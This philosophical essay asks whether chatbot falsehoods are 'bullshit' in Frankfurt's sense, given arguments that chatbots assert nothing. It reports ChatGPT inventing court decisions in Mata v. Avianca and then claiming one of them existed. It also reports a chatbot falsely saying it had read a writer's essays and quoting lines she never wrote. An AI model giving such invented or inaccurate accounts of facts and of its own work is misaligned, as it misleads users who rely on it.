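# Whether chatbot falsehoods are bullshit if chatbots make no assertions

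## What Frankfurt meant by bullshit and how the word came to chatbots

In philosophy, "bullshit" is a technical term for speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the word this sense in 1986. Since 2022, journalists, computer scientists and philosophers have applied it to chatbots, programs such as OpenAI's ChatGPT that answer typed questions in fluent prose, some of it false. The word seems to fit these falsehoods well, but bullshitting looks like a dishonest way of asserting things. Many philosophers hold that chatbots assert nothing, whatever their outputs look like (the no-assertion view), and some hold that chatbots do not even say anything. If these philosophers are right, it is hard to see how a chatbot's falsehoods could be bullshit.

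### Frankfurt's bullshitter

Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* first appeared in the journal *Raritan*, and Princeton University Press published it as a short book in 2005. Frankfurt (2005) distinguishes honest speakers, liars and bullshitters by how the facts guide what they say. An honest speaker says only what he believes to be true, and the facts constrain a liar almost as closely, because the statement he believes to be false has to fit among the listener's other beliefs without contradicting the truths around it. A bullshitter pays attention to the facts only so far as they help him get away with what he says. He picks out or makes up whatever suits his purpose, and fakes the surrounding context too if he needs to.

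One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who speaks grandly about the Founding Fathers and their divine guidance. The orator wants the crowd to think he is a patriot. He isn't trying to change anyone's mind about American history, and whether God guided the Founders doesn't matter for his purpose.

It follows that bullshit can be true. Frankfurt compares it to a counterfeit, which may copy the original exactly and still be a fake, because the fault lies in how someone made it. His is therefore a process-based account: something is bullshit because of the way it came about. (The philosopher G. A. Cohen later proposed an output-based rival, which looks for the fault in the text itself.)

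Frankfurt's best-known claim is that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lies are. His argument is more about habits than about the damage any single remark does. A liar defies the truth but has to keep track of it, so lying leaves his capacity for honesty more or less intact. Someone who talks for long enough without regard to the facts may lose the habit of attending to them. Kotzee (2019), in *Bullshit Assertion*, reports an objection from the philosopher Jonathan Webber that if Frankfurt were right, we should condemn an exposed bullshitter more harshly than an exposed liar, but we do the reverse. Frankfurt had noticed the same leniency and left it to his readers to explain. He did suggest that people take a lie as a personal affront, and if that is the reason, our greater anger at liars is little evidence of which does more harm to truth.

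### Does bullshit need deceit?

Frankfurt gives two different answers to this question, and much of the later argument about chatbots turns on which one a reader adopts.

Frankfurt draws the first from an anecdote about Fania Pascal, who knew Ludwig Wittgenstein in Cambridge in the 1930s. She was in a nursing home after having her tonsils out when Wittgenstein called, and she croaked that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He replied, disgusted, that she did not know what a run-over dog feels like. Her offence in Wittgenstein's eyes was to offer a description without even trying to get it right, and Frankfurt calls this indifference to how things really are the essence of bullshit. He points out that Pascal was not lying, since she did feel terrible, and that she had not made a careless mistake. She also hides nothing from anyone in the story.

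The example is a strange basis for a definition. Practical Ethics' *The Weaponization of Bullshit* (2022) argues that Pascal used a perfectly comprehensible figure of speech and that the bullshit came from Wittgenstein. That seems right about Pascal, but Frankfurt partly agrees. He calls Wittgenstein's reaction absurdly intolerant and is careful to describe how her remark looked to Wittgenstein as she portrays him. The anecdote is therefore weak evidence that Frankfurt would have called her remark bullshit. However, the sentence about the essence of bullshit is in his own voice, and it doesn't mention deceit.

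Some twenty pages later the account changes. Frankfurt now writes that the bullshitter may not want to deceive us about the facts, or about what he believes, but must try to deceive us about what he is doing. He passes himself off as someone trying to communicate the truth, and Frankfurt calls this misrepresentation his "only indispensably distinctive characteristic". On this version a bullshitter must intend to mislead an audience, which requires much more than a lack of concern for the truth.

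Frankfurt's treatment of the bull session supports the stricter version. In a bull session, friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex to hear how they sound, and everyone understands that nobody is committed to them. Such talk is loosely tied to truth, as bullshit is, but Frankfurt holds that it is not bullshit because nobody pretends otherwise. If a lack of concern for truth were enough to make talk bullshit, the bull session would seem to count.

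Frankfurt, however, places advertising, with public relations and politics, among the classic paradigms of bullshit. He remarks that its practitioners use market research and opinion polling to get every word exactly right, though they do not care whether the words are true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue that many advertisers do not conceal what they are doing, since the public expects them to say misleading things. Marlboro's cowboy advertisements, for example, hardly passed for the company's sincere opinion about the courage of smokers. One could answer that an advertisement still imitates a frank recommendation, and that this is pretence enough. Frankfurt's text does not settle the question.

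The philosopher Andreas Stokke has condensed the account into four conditions, which Fisher (2024) sets out in a paper on language models:

1. The bullshitter is indifferent to whether what she says is true or false.
2. She is indifferent to her audience's beliefs.
3. She means to hide from her listeners the fact that she is bullshitting.
4. Nobody can bullshit and lie in one and the same remark.

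Fisher gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people make this town the wonderful place it is. He does not know whether this is true (the town may owe everything to its natural resources), and he does not care whether his listeners believe it, as long as they think he is sincere.

Critics have produced counterexamples to all four conditions. Kotzee describes a student who cannot answer an exam question and instead writes a careful essay on neighbouring matters, avoiding every statement that might be false. The student is plainly bullshitting but cares whether each sentence is true. Frankfurt himself later conceded a counterexample to the fourth condition, as Stokke and Fallis (2025) recount in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*. An advertiser who decides what to say without caring about the truth may also happen to know that the claim is false, and is then both lying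 and bullshitting.

That concession shows that a speaker can know the truth and still be indifferent to it, and Stokke and Fallis use this point to sharpen the first condition. On their tentative proposal, a speaker who says that *p* is not guided by the truth if she would say it for the same reasons whether she believed it true or false. Louise, for example, wants to sell an umbrella to a customer bound for Chicago, so she tells him that it always rains there. She is lying, because she believes this is false. She is also bullshitting, because she would have said it for the same reason had she believed it. Jerry, who invents a dinner with his mother to get out of an invitation, is lying but not bullshitting, since if the dinner had been real, he would have mentioned it because it was real.

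The phrase "indifference to truth" is also ambiguous. It can mean simply having no concern for truth (the thin reading) or having an attitude of not caring about it (the thick reading). Someone who repeats a rumour without ever considering whether it is true is indifferent only in the thin sense, while someone who considers the question and doesn't care about the answer is indifferent in both. Frankfurt's wording shifts between the two senses, which matters little when the speakers are human. Until recently, as Fisher observes, everyone in this literature took for granted that bullshitters have minds.

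### Saying, asserting and assertoric force

Frankfurt describes bullshitting in passing as "making assertions" while attending only to what it suits one to say. He offers no theory of assertion, but Kotzee takes the description at face value and reads Frankfurt's bullshit as dishonest assertion, which corrupts the practice of asserting, as lying does. On this reading, a chatbot that makes no assertions cannot bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, so whether chatbot falsehoods are bullshit depends partly on what an assertion is.

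To assert something is to present it as true and take responsibility for its truth. If a neighbour tells you that the last bus leaves at eleven and it left at ten, you can hold her responsible for the mistake. Kotzee explains assertion by its social use, which is to supply one another with information. Lying depends on this use, since nobody would listen to liars if most speakers were not honest most of the time. Many philosophers add that a norm governs assertion, but they disagree about what it is. Some hold that one should assert only what is true, and others that one should assert only what one believes, has justification for, or knows.

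Saying something requires less than asserting it. To say something is to express a proposition as a speaker, whether or not one vouches for its truth. An actor who shouts, as part of a play, that the theatre is on fire says that it is but does not assert it.

The neighbour's words have assertoric force, which the actor's lack. The same sentence can have it on one occasion and not on another. A sound engineer who says "it's raining outside" into a microphone to check the level isn't telling anyone about the weather. If she repeats the words in the same tone to a colleague looking for his coat, she is telling him that it's raining.

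### How a chatbot comes to cite a case that does not exist

Engineers build a chatbot in two broad stages. First they train a large language model, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word in vast amounts of text. The training procedure adjusts the numbers whenever a prediction is off. Fisher explains that words acquire something like coordinates in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so that "dog" and "cat" lie close together in some respects and apart in others. Given the words so far, the model computes which are likely to come next, and the program picks among the likely ones with some randomness. After "The capital of France is" comes "Paris", because that is what people have mostly written. In the second stage, engineers train the model to answer questions. People or other programs grade its answers or check them against a known solution, and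 further training makes highly graded kinds of answer more probable. This training favors accuracy to the extent that the graders can detect and reward it.

A lawsuit drew wide attention to what such a system can produce. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents showing that a bankruptcy had suspended the time limit, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of super search engine. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge's ruling on the lawyers' conduct, quotes the prompts. Schwartz first told the program to argue the point, then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases. The judge wrote that the chatbot "complied by making them up".

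Six of the decisions the lawyers submitted to the court did not exist. The most elaborate, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number and the names of real federal judges. Judge Castel called its legal analysis gibberish. The decision begins as a claim for the wrongful death of one Varghese, then becomes a complaint by another who missed a flight because of overbooking. It also cites other decisions, several of which do not exist either. This closely resembles the faking of context that Frankfurt attributes to the bullshitter, but the resemblance does not establish who, if anyone, was bullshitting.

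When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. He later swore that this had confirmed his suspicion that the program was responding "without regard for the truth". The phrase closely matches Frankfurt's definition of bullshit, but it isn't evidence of how ChatGPT works. It comes from a lawyer who was facing sanctions and whose explanations Castel found shifting and contradictory.

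In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Peter LoDuca signed a filing under penalty of perjury without looking at any of the decisions it cited. Later, to gain time, he told the court that he was away on vacation, which was an ordinary lie because he knew it was false. Signing the filing was closer to what Frankfurt meant by bullshit, but LoDuca said he had relied on a colleague of more than twenty-five years, and misplaced trust is not the same as indifference to the truth. Judge Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 and made the respondents write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

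### From commentary to definition

Writers had connected Frankfurt with language models before ChatGPT existed. The philosopher Raphaël Millière did so in September 2020, in Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020), an essay on OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3. The comparison became common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Ethan Mollick, in an early article that Fisher quotes, called the program a "consummate bullshitter" and said he meant the term technically. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2022), in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, called it the greatest bullshitter ever by Frankfurt's definition, because its makers had trained it to produce plausible text without any source of truth in the training. The Observer ran a column by Malik (2022), *Mimic, Bullshitter and Machine*, under a headline about ChatGPT's "fluent bullshit". By January 2023, Crooked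 Timber's *What CHATGPT Reveals about the Collapse of Political/Corporate Support for Humanities/Higher Education* (2023), whose author had found the program inventing publications under his name, acknowledged that he was not the first to use the word.

These writers used the word in different senses. Mollick glossed bullshit as convincing nonsense "devoid of truth", whereas Frankfurt insists that bullshit may be true. Narayanan and Kapoor defined it as speech intended to persuade, which does not fit Frankfurt's orator, who does not care what his audience believes about the Founding Fathers. They also noted that a language model asked to judge the accuracy of its own proposed answers did far better than chance, a qualification that much of the later commentary left out.

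Hicks, Humphries and Slater published *ChatGPT is bullshit* in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024. When the linguist Mark Liberman posted the abstract on a blog, in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, several commenters replied that people had been saying this since the program came out. Liberman's own verdict was "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy". The charge was indeed old, but the paper gave it definitions. It treats bullshit as a genus with two named species:

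- *Bullshit (general)* is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth.
- *Soft bullshit* is bullshit produced without an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to.
- *Hard bullshit* is bullshit produced with such an intention.

Soft and hard bullshit correspond to the two strands in Frankfurt's essay. Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, says that Frankfurt only sometimes requires deceit. The three philosophers' general definition of bullshit requires indifference to truth only in the thin sense of a lack of concern for it. They conclude that ChatGPT is at least a soft bullshitter and, on more controversial assumptions about intention, perhaps a hard one. But all three definitions (general, soft and hard) involve an utterance and someone who makes it.

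Hicks, Humphries and Slater propose "bullshit" to replace two other words. They argue that "lie" is wrong because a liar makes a statement he believes is false and intends someone to believe it. Lying requires some concern with how things are, if only to misreport them, and in their view the designers of language models built them to produce convincing text and not to represent the world at all.

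"ChatGPT is bullshit" rejects "hallucination", the usual term in the industry, on several counts. A person who hallucinates has a perceptual experience that has gone wrong, and a language model perceives nothing. The word also suggests that better inputs would fix the problem, and the paper judges that attempts to do this, such as connecting a chatbot to a database, have had limited success. It shares the journalist Benj Edwards's worry that talk of hallucination lets companies blame the model for their own faults. Edwards preferred "confabulation", the psychologist's term for filling a gap in memory without meaning to deceive. The paper objects that both words imply something exceptional happens when the output is false, while on its account the same process produces true and false outputs. The text of *Varghese*, for example, correctly cites *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a genuine Supreme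 Court decision, but attributes to it a passage that the decision does not contain.

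## Reasons for thinking that chatbots assert nothing

When ChatGPT told Steven Schwartz that *Varghese* was a real case, it seemed to make a false assertion. On the no-assertion view, it asserted nothing. Philosophers who hold this view disagree about what chatbots lack: understanding, beliefs and intentions, a grasp of other minds, or a place among the people who can be wrong and be held responsible for it.

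Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons for taking seriously the view that chatbots do make assertions. First, people use chatbots because much of the output is informative, and informing people is arguably what chatbots are for. Second, chatbots seem to do different things with words. A false sentence counts as an error in an answer to a factual question but not in a story that the user requested, which makes sense only if some outputs present things as facts and others do not. Third, chatbots behave much as people do after asserting something. They give reasons when a user challenges them, mostly avoid contradicting themselves, and back down when the user shows that they were wrong. Williams and Bayne don't think this proves that chatbots assert things, but it does mean that anyone who denies it should explain what is missing.

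### Understanding, belief and intention

The simplest argument is that asserting a sentence requires understanding it, and chatbots do not understand their sentences, so they assert nothing. People who deny that chatbots understand usually argue that language models learn from text and have never seen anything red or felt sad, so they can learn at most how the words "red" and "sad" combine with other words.

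Williams and Bayne reply that this proves too little. People can grasp addition or infinity without sight, and for such concepts it may be enough to know what follows from what. Blind people partly understand "red" in this way. Researchers have also found structures inside text-only models that correspond to structures in the world, and most leading chatbots now process images and sound as well as text. Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots partly understand many words, perhaps better than a young child does.

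A speaker can understand her words without asserting them, as a sound engineer does when testing a microphone. Many philosophers add that an asserter must be capable of belief. Liars assert things they don't believe, but Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match one's beliefs. An asserter also needs intentions. Ants that happen to trace an English sentence in the sand have not said anything, because they did not intend to produce speech. So if chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, they cannot assert anything, and the ant example suggests that they cannot say anything either.

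*Chatbot apologies* (2025) concludes that chatbots make no assertions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) considers a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup and which now names France as world champions. According to the paper, the chatbot neither literally believes this nor literally intends to deceive anyone.

Williams and Bayne answer that belief comes in degrees, and that some models have internal states that track whether a sentence is true. On intentions, they cite 2023 work by Eric Todd and colleagues, who found compact internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish or giving a word's opposite. The researchers could start or interrupt the task by altering these states. Such a state guides what the model does, as an intention would. However, a state that represents "give the opposite" falls short of an intention to tell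 somebody something.

Almotahari (2025), who accepts the no-assertion view, raises a more general difficulty for it in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*. A defender of chatbots could concede that assertion requires belief and intention, and call what chatbots do "quasi-assertion". If people learn from quasi-assertions in the same way as from assertions, the no-assertion view is right only about what to call them. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller make this point with an airport loudspeaker. Passengers seem to learn from an announcement in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it.

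### Keeping track of other minds

Paul Grice's influential 1957 account requires a speaker to intend her hearer to form a belief, to intend him to recognize that intention, and to intend him to form the belief partly because he recognizes it. Robert Stalnaker's account requires her to keep track of the common ground, roughly what everyone in the conversation already believes. On both accounts, asserting requires the ability to represent what other people think. If chatbots lack this ability, or do not use it when they produce text, they do not assert.

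Early tests suggested that language models could reason about other people's beliefs, but more detailed studies found that small changes to the tests often made the models fail. Williams and Bayne accept this but reply that requiring such reasoning for assertion may be too strict, because adults in ordinary conversation often rely on cruder shortcuts, and children under three arguably cannot form intentions about other people's intentions.

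A newer experiment, reported in *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026), uses a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore noticed. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting that it is raining implies that the speaker believes it. The researchers gave 12 models 200 such sentences, each from a speaker called Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models rated the sentences between ordinary remarks and contradictions, as people do. The researchers then changed the story so that Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and adds "but I don't believe that." The models can evidently tell reading aloud from asserting. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, they accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often than when Robin asserted it, while acceptance of an ordinary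 sentence rose by only 6 points.

The models do not seem to do this by thinking about Robin's mind. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what it could say in various states of evidence and belief, and separately what state a speaker must be in to say each thing. If the models were reasoning about speakers, the two sets of answers should have matched, but they did not. Some models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers. This supports the objection that chatbots lack what Grice asks for, although the test covered mostly smaller open models and asked about Robin's remarks, not the models' own answers to users.

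### What a speaker has to lose

On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls normative accounts, norms are essential to assertion. Peter Pagin compares these norms to the rules of chess. People cannot play chess unless its rules are in force, and a speaker cannot assert anything unless the norm of assertion applies to her utterance. Chatbots therefore assert nothing if the norm does not apply to what they produce. But the norm may apply only to speakers who understand it or commit themselves to it, in which case this argument adds little to the ones about understanding and intention.

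In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) offer a different test, arguing that an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function and that the agents it deals with must be able to impose sanctions on it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to represent how things are. Butlin and Viebahn hold that a model trained only to predict the next word cannot assert, because its outputs have at most the function of being statistically likely. If engineers also tune the model for correctness, its outputs may acquire the function of being true. Butlin and Viebahn therefore allow that some chatbots produce outputs with a descriptive function.

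Their case against these chatbots rests on sanctions, by which they mean chiefly a loss of credibility. If your neighbor is wrong about the last bus, you trust her less next time. As Williams and Bayne set out the argument, a speaker is open to sanction only if:

- the agents it deals with keep track of its credibility;
- it is sensitive to the fact that they do so;
- losing credibility is bad for it.

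Users keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this because human ratings of their answers shape them during training. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for any current chatbot. The loss would have to go against the chatbot's interests, and a system probably can't have interests unless it is conscious or cares about something in itself or its surroundings.

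To show why interests matter, they imagine a thermometer with a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users keep track of its accuracy, and their verdicts affect how it works. Yet it seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, or that pressing the button penalizes it. A company that retrains a chatbot after complaints seems to do much the same thing on a larger scale. In a keynote lecture, the linguist David Schlangen (2025) similarly holds that something is a commitment only if breaking it can have consequences.

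The thermometer example shows that responding to feedback is not enough for assertion, but it doesn't show that assertion also requires interests, because a thermometer lacks much else. Williams and Bayne note that it can't explain or defend a reading, doesn't switch between reporting and storytelling, and has nothing much like a belief. If a thermometer had all these features, it would be less obvious that it does nothing like asserting.

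Butlin and Viebahn are right that asserting involves answering for what one says, and it is hard to see how a chatbot does that. If a user complains that a chatbot invented a case, it will probably produce an apology. *Chatbot apologies* argues that this is not a real apology, since repeating other people's first-person sentences does not give a program beliefs about itself. The chatbot may also suffer no bad consequences for having invented the case.

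### Whether chatbots can cooperate

Almotahari's own argument starts from Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity. Cooperative speakers take account of what their partners want from the conversation and try to get things right for them. Almotahari calls this disposition discursive respect and argues as follows:

1. Cooperative speech requires discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect, so they cannot speak cooperatively.
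3. To assert something, a speaker must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that people do in the best cases of assertion.
4. This takes the ability to speak cooperatively.
5. Therefore present language models cannot assert anything.

Almotahari defends the controversial claim, that models are incapable of discursive respect, by looking at how we may treat them. In a joint activity that depends on cooperation, we owe respect to a partner who shows it to us. If you ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help, then wish him luck and leave as he starts to explain, you have treated him badly. But if you close a browser tab while a chatbot is still answering, you owe it no apology. Almotahari infers that chatbots do not have discursive respect for us, since otherwise we would owe it to them in return. Some people do feel they should be polite to chatbots. Almotahari compares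 them to players who dislike hurting animals in a video game while knowing the animals aren't real.

This also gives Almotahari a reply to the loudspeaker example. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, chatbots cannot do it. If it does not, quasi-assertion passes on knowledge differently from human assertion, perhaps more as macaque signals do.

The argument is weakest where it infers what chatbots are like from what we owe them. Almotahari suggests that we owe them nothing because disrespect cannot hurt them or make them feel small. But a system might reliably serve other people's purposes without minding how they treat it. Almotahari would deny that this is respect, on the ground that respect from a partner creates an obligation to return it. The argument therefore depends heavily on the definition of respect, and also on that of assertion, a word Almotahari uses in a technical sense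 that excludes the speech of very young children. These definitions rest on much the same thought as Butlin and Viebahn's argument, that nothing can go badly for a chatbot.

Almotahari ends by doubting whether models know what English sentences mean. Someone who could sort finished chess games into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, would not really understand winning. Similarly, Almotahari argues, to understand truth one must know how to aim at it when asserting things. Models that cannot have discursive respect do not know how to do this, which is why Almotahari thinks even "bullshitter" may be too kind a word for them. If they do not understand what it is for a sentence to be true, it is unclear how they could know what the sentence means. However, the sentence on the screen might have a meaning even if the model doesn't know it.

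### Mallory's fictionalism

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) denies that the sentences a chatbot produces literally have meaning. Fictionalism is the view that users make believe that a chatbot speaks, and that it speaks only within that make-believe. Mallory restricts the view to the chatbots that existed when the paper appeared.

The first step in the argument is the claim that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless. Mallory takes three arguments for this from the philosophy of language. Some philosophers hold that a word refers to something only if its user has the right causal connection to earlier uses of the word. Others hold that words get their meaning from what speakers intend to communicate. A third group holds that speakers must follow conventions, which requires that they could have done otherwise. Chatbots appear to meet none of these conditions, though Mallory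 concedes that philosophers have seldom explained why a program trained on human writing would lack the causal connection.

If the outputs are meaningless, people who find meaning in them may seem deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum drew that conclusion in the 1960s about users of ELIZA, a simple program that played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR by turning users' remarks into questions. His secretary had watched him build it, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. Mallory doubts that she was deluded. If she had believed that DOCTOR was a person, she would have thought she was among the first to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. More probably she was like a theatergoer who cries when a character dies and would rather not have a colleague watching.

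Mallory's second step is to explain this behavior with Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. A prop is an object that determines what the players of a game are to imagine. If an actor stabs Caesar with a banana, the audience is to imagine a dagger, regardless of what the banana's grower intended. Text can also be a prop, even if nobody wrote it. Walton imagines cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the opening of a story about three bears, which people could enjoy as a story. When ELIZA produced a question about the user's family, the text was a prop, and the user was to imagine that DOCTOR, a character in the game, had asked the question.

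The third step is to explain how people learn facts from a game. We sometimes play to find out about the real world, as when we imagine Italy as a boot to remember where a town is. Mallory's main example is a pocket calculator. No one intends the particular marks that appear on its display, and the calculator does not know what numerals are. We still treat it as answering our questions, and we learn from it because its outputs reliably match the correct sums. We can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but its outputs are not reliable in this way. Similarly, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on Mallory's view, but listeners can set aside the pretense that Siri speaks and still learn when the film is on.

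Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's fictionalism puts chatbots on the same level as calculators. Mallory accepts that modern chatbots are more convincing characters but denies that they are closer to being real speakers. Williams and Bayne think they are closer, because they may have much of a speaker's behavior and internal organization. Fictionalism also fits some users badly. Schwartz, who relied on ChatGPT's answers in court, was not obviously engaged in make-believe. Mallory allows that some people are simply mistaken about what chatbots are, but fictionalism explains less if such mistakes are common.

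*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) proposes that the character is real. On this view, the user and the model each predict what the other will do, and a character with a mind emerges from their exchange. The paper relies on a theory, associated with Daniel Dennett, that a thing has a mind if we cannot feasibly predict its behavior without treating it as having one. The character could then have the missing beliefs. But the paper leaves open whether the character is conscious, so it does not clearly establish that the character has the interests that Butlin and Viebahn require.

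### Whether chatbot text has meaning

In *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, Stone and Stojnić (2026) reject the first step of Mallory's argument. They begin with a conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in 2025. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. Without retrieving the essays, it praised them, said it was reading "every word", and quoted lines she had never written. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can call these outputs false only if they mean something.

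Three claims about chatbots cannot all be true: their text is meaningful; text is meaningful only if whatever produced it had communicative intentions; and chatbots have no such intentions. Mallory accepts that meaning requires these intentions and denies that chatbot text is literally meaningful. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), argue that ChatGPT has intentions and beliefs and can make assertions. Stone and Stojnić think both sides have accepted a mistaken theory of language. In their view, meaning does not depend on communicative intentions even when people speak.

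Their evidence includes slips of the tongue. A quiz contestant who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" has said something false and will lose the point. The word "rats" keeps its usual meaning even though she did not intend to use it. Similarly, a doctor might mean to remind his child about a test at 4pm but send the message to a nurse by mistake. If the nurse then tests a patient at 4pm, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

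Stone and Stojnić also have to show that chatbots produce words, since waves that leave letter shapes on a beach do not. In their view, a speaker produces a particular word when she selects it from a mental store, and the stored item traces back through other speakers to the word's first use. "Racket" meaning a bat and "racket" meaning a noise are therefore two words with different histories. A language model trained on text that people produced learns to represent the two words differently, and it selects between them when it generates a sentence. Its output follows the conventions of English even if the model does not intend to follow them, just as a chess program makes real moves without intending to obey the rules.

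The slips of the tongue do not settle the matter. The contestant and the doctor have many other intentions, and Mallory could say that their words have meaning because such people generally mean what they say. The account of words is a better reply because it explains why chatbot sentences differ from marks in the sand and supplies the causal connection that Mallory admits philosophers have not shown to be missing. It also fits our judgment that some chatbot outputs are false. If outputs were literally meaningless, none could be literally false, including ChatGPT's reply that *Varghese* exists.

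Fictionalism could still be true without its first step. A user might make believe that a speaker is present while reading sentences that really have meanings. Stone and Stojnić's conclusion is compatible with this, because they do not claim that the chatbot itself means, says or asserts anything.

### Speaking on someone else's behalf

Another proposal is that chatbots take part in real assertions made by people. In 2013 Philip Nickel compared artificial speech to a father sending his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. She does the talking as his proxy, but he is responsible for the request. Green and Michel (2022) apply the idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for whatever the system produces. Butlin and Viebahn also accept that people can use AI to generate proxy assertions.

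The proposal works well for the documents in the Avianca case, but less well for the earlier conversation between Schwartz and ChatGPT. Once Peter LoDuca had signed the filing, its claims about *Varghese* were his, regardless of what had produced the text. But nobody at OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's reply about *Varghese* or decided to vouch for it, so it is hard to say whose assertion the reply would have been.

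Williams and Bayne take a second objection from Butlin and Viebahn. Some proxies only deliver a message, like someone who reads out another person's statement. If chatbots are like this, the proposal doesn't account for how much of the content they produce themselves. Other proxies can decide what to say for the people they represent. Such a proxy makes its own assertions about what those people think, so it must have whatever abilities assertion requires. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* adds that when someone makes a claim, we are entitled to demand reasons from that speaker in particular. We can blame the company that owns a chatbot, but the company is not the speaker we were talking to.

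### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne themselves propose that chatbots partly assert. Their example is a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. But she may only half understand the word, can't reason well about what her listener knows, and doesn't worry about her credibility. They call this proto-assertion. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of an asserter, or has them only to a limited degree.

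They think that the objections to chatbot assertion mostly show that chatbots have partial understanding, states somewhat like beliefs, and some sensitivity to correction. Chatbots need not resemble toddlers in detail. They may understand more words than a toddler does while having less at stake in a conversation. Green and Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts because they think one either promises, bets or asserts something or does not. But children learn to assert gradually, and it is hard to believe that they begin at a single moment.

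The proposal's weakness is that it treats the features of assertion as if more of one could make up for less of another. That is plausible for understanding and for tracking other people's beliefs, but less so for responsibility. When a toddler says "zoo!", we don't hold her fully responsible for the claim, and an adult who knows where she spent the day can correct her. A chatbot may sound far more authoritative than a toddler without being any more able to answer for what it says. If assertion requires answering for a claim, better understanding alone will never turn proto-assertion into assertion.

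### How much each view leaves standing

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that whether a model has said something when it outputs "The capital of France is Paris" depends on the framework one brings to the question. The views above do rest on different theories of language, but they can still be placed on a ladder according to how much each grants to chatbots. From the bottom up:

1. *Marks.* For Mallory, chatbot outputs are literally only marks, which readers use as props.
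2. *Meaningful sentences.* Stone and Stojnić hold that the outputs are sentences with their ordinary meanings and can be true or false. Proxy assertion in its simplest form needs nothing more from the chatbot, because a person or firm does the asserting.
3. *Saying.* A chatbot would be on this rung if, like an actor, it said things without asserting them. Butlin and Viebahn's argument leaves this possible, since it concerns only assertion. The example of the ants counts against it if chatbots have no intentions.
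4. *Proto-assertion.* Williams and Bayne place present chatbots here, along with toddlers.
5. *Assertion.* Cappelen and Dever place ChatGPT here. Mallory's chatbots also reach this rung, but only as characters in a game of make-believe.

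## Whether bullshitting requires an assertion

If bullshit is dishonest assertion, as Kotzee reads Frankfurt, the no-assertion view seems to clear chatbots of it:

1. Bullshitting is a way of asserting something.
2. Chatbots assert nothing.
3. Therefore, chatbots do not bullshit.

Anyone who accepts the no-assertion view but thinks that chatbots bullshit must reject the first premise. One could also accept the whole argument and still call the output bullshit. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* points out that people can speak bullshit without bullshitting. A reader who trusts a reputable newspaper may repeat a fake story that fooled its editors. Her words are bullshit, but only the person who made the story up was bullshitting. A chatbot that repeats a rumor from its training data may be like this reader. However, nobody had made up *Varghese* before ChatGPT produced it,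 so that case has no earlier bullshitter.

The first premise may be stronger than the argument needs. Perhaps a bullshitter need only say something, as an actor says lines without asserting them. The argument then becomes:

1. Bullshitting requires saying something.
2. Chatbots say nothing.
3. Therefore, chatbots do not bullshit.

This first premise is easier to defend, but the second now denies more to chatbots. Whether each version succeeds depends on the most that chatbots can do with words:

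| The most that chatbots produce | Does the argument from asserting succeed? | Does the argument from saying succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Marks | Yes | Yes |
| Meaningful sentences that nobody says | Yes | Yes |
| Things they say without asserting | Yes | No |
| Proto-assertions | Only so far as these fall short of assertions | No |
| Assertions | No | No |

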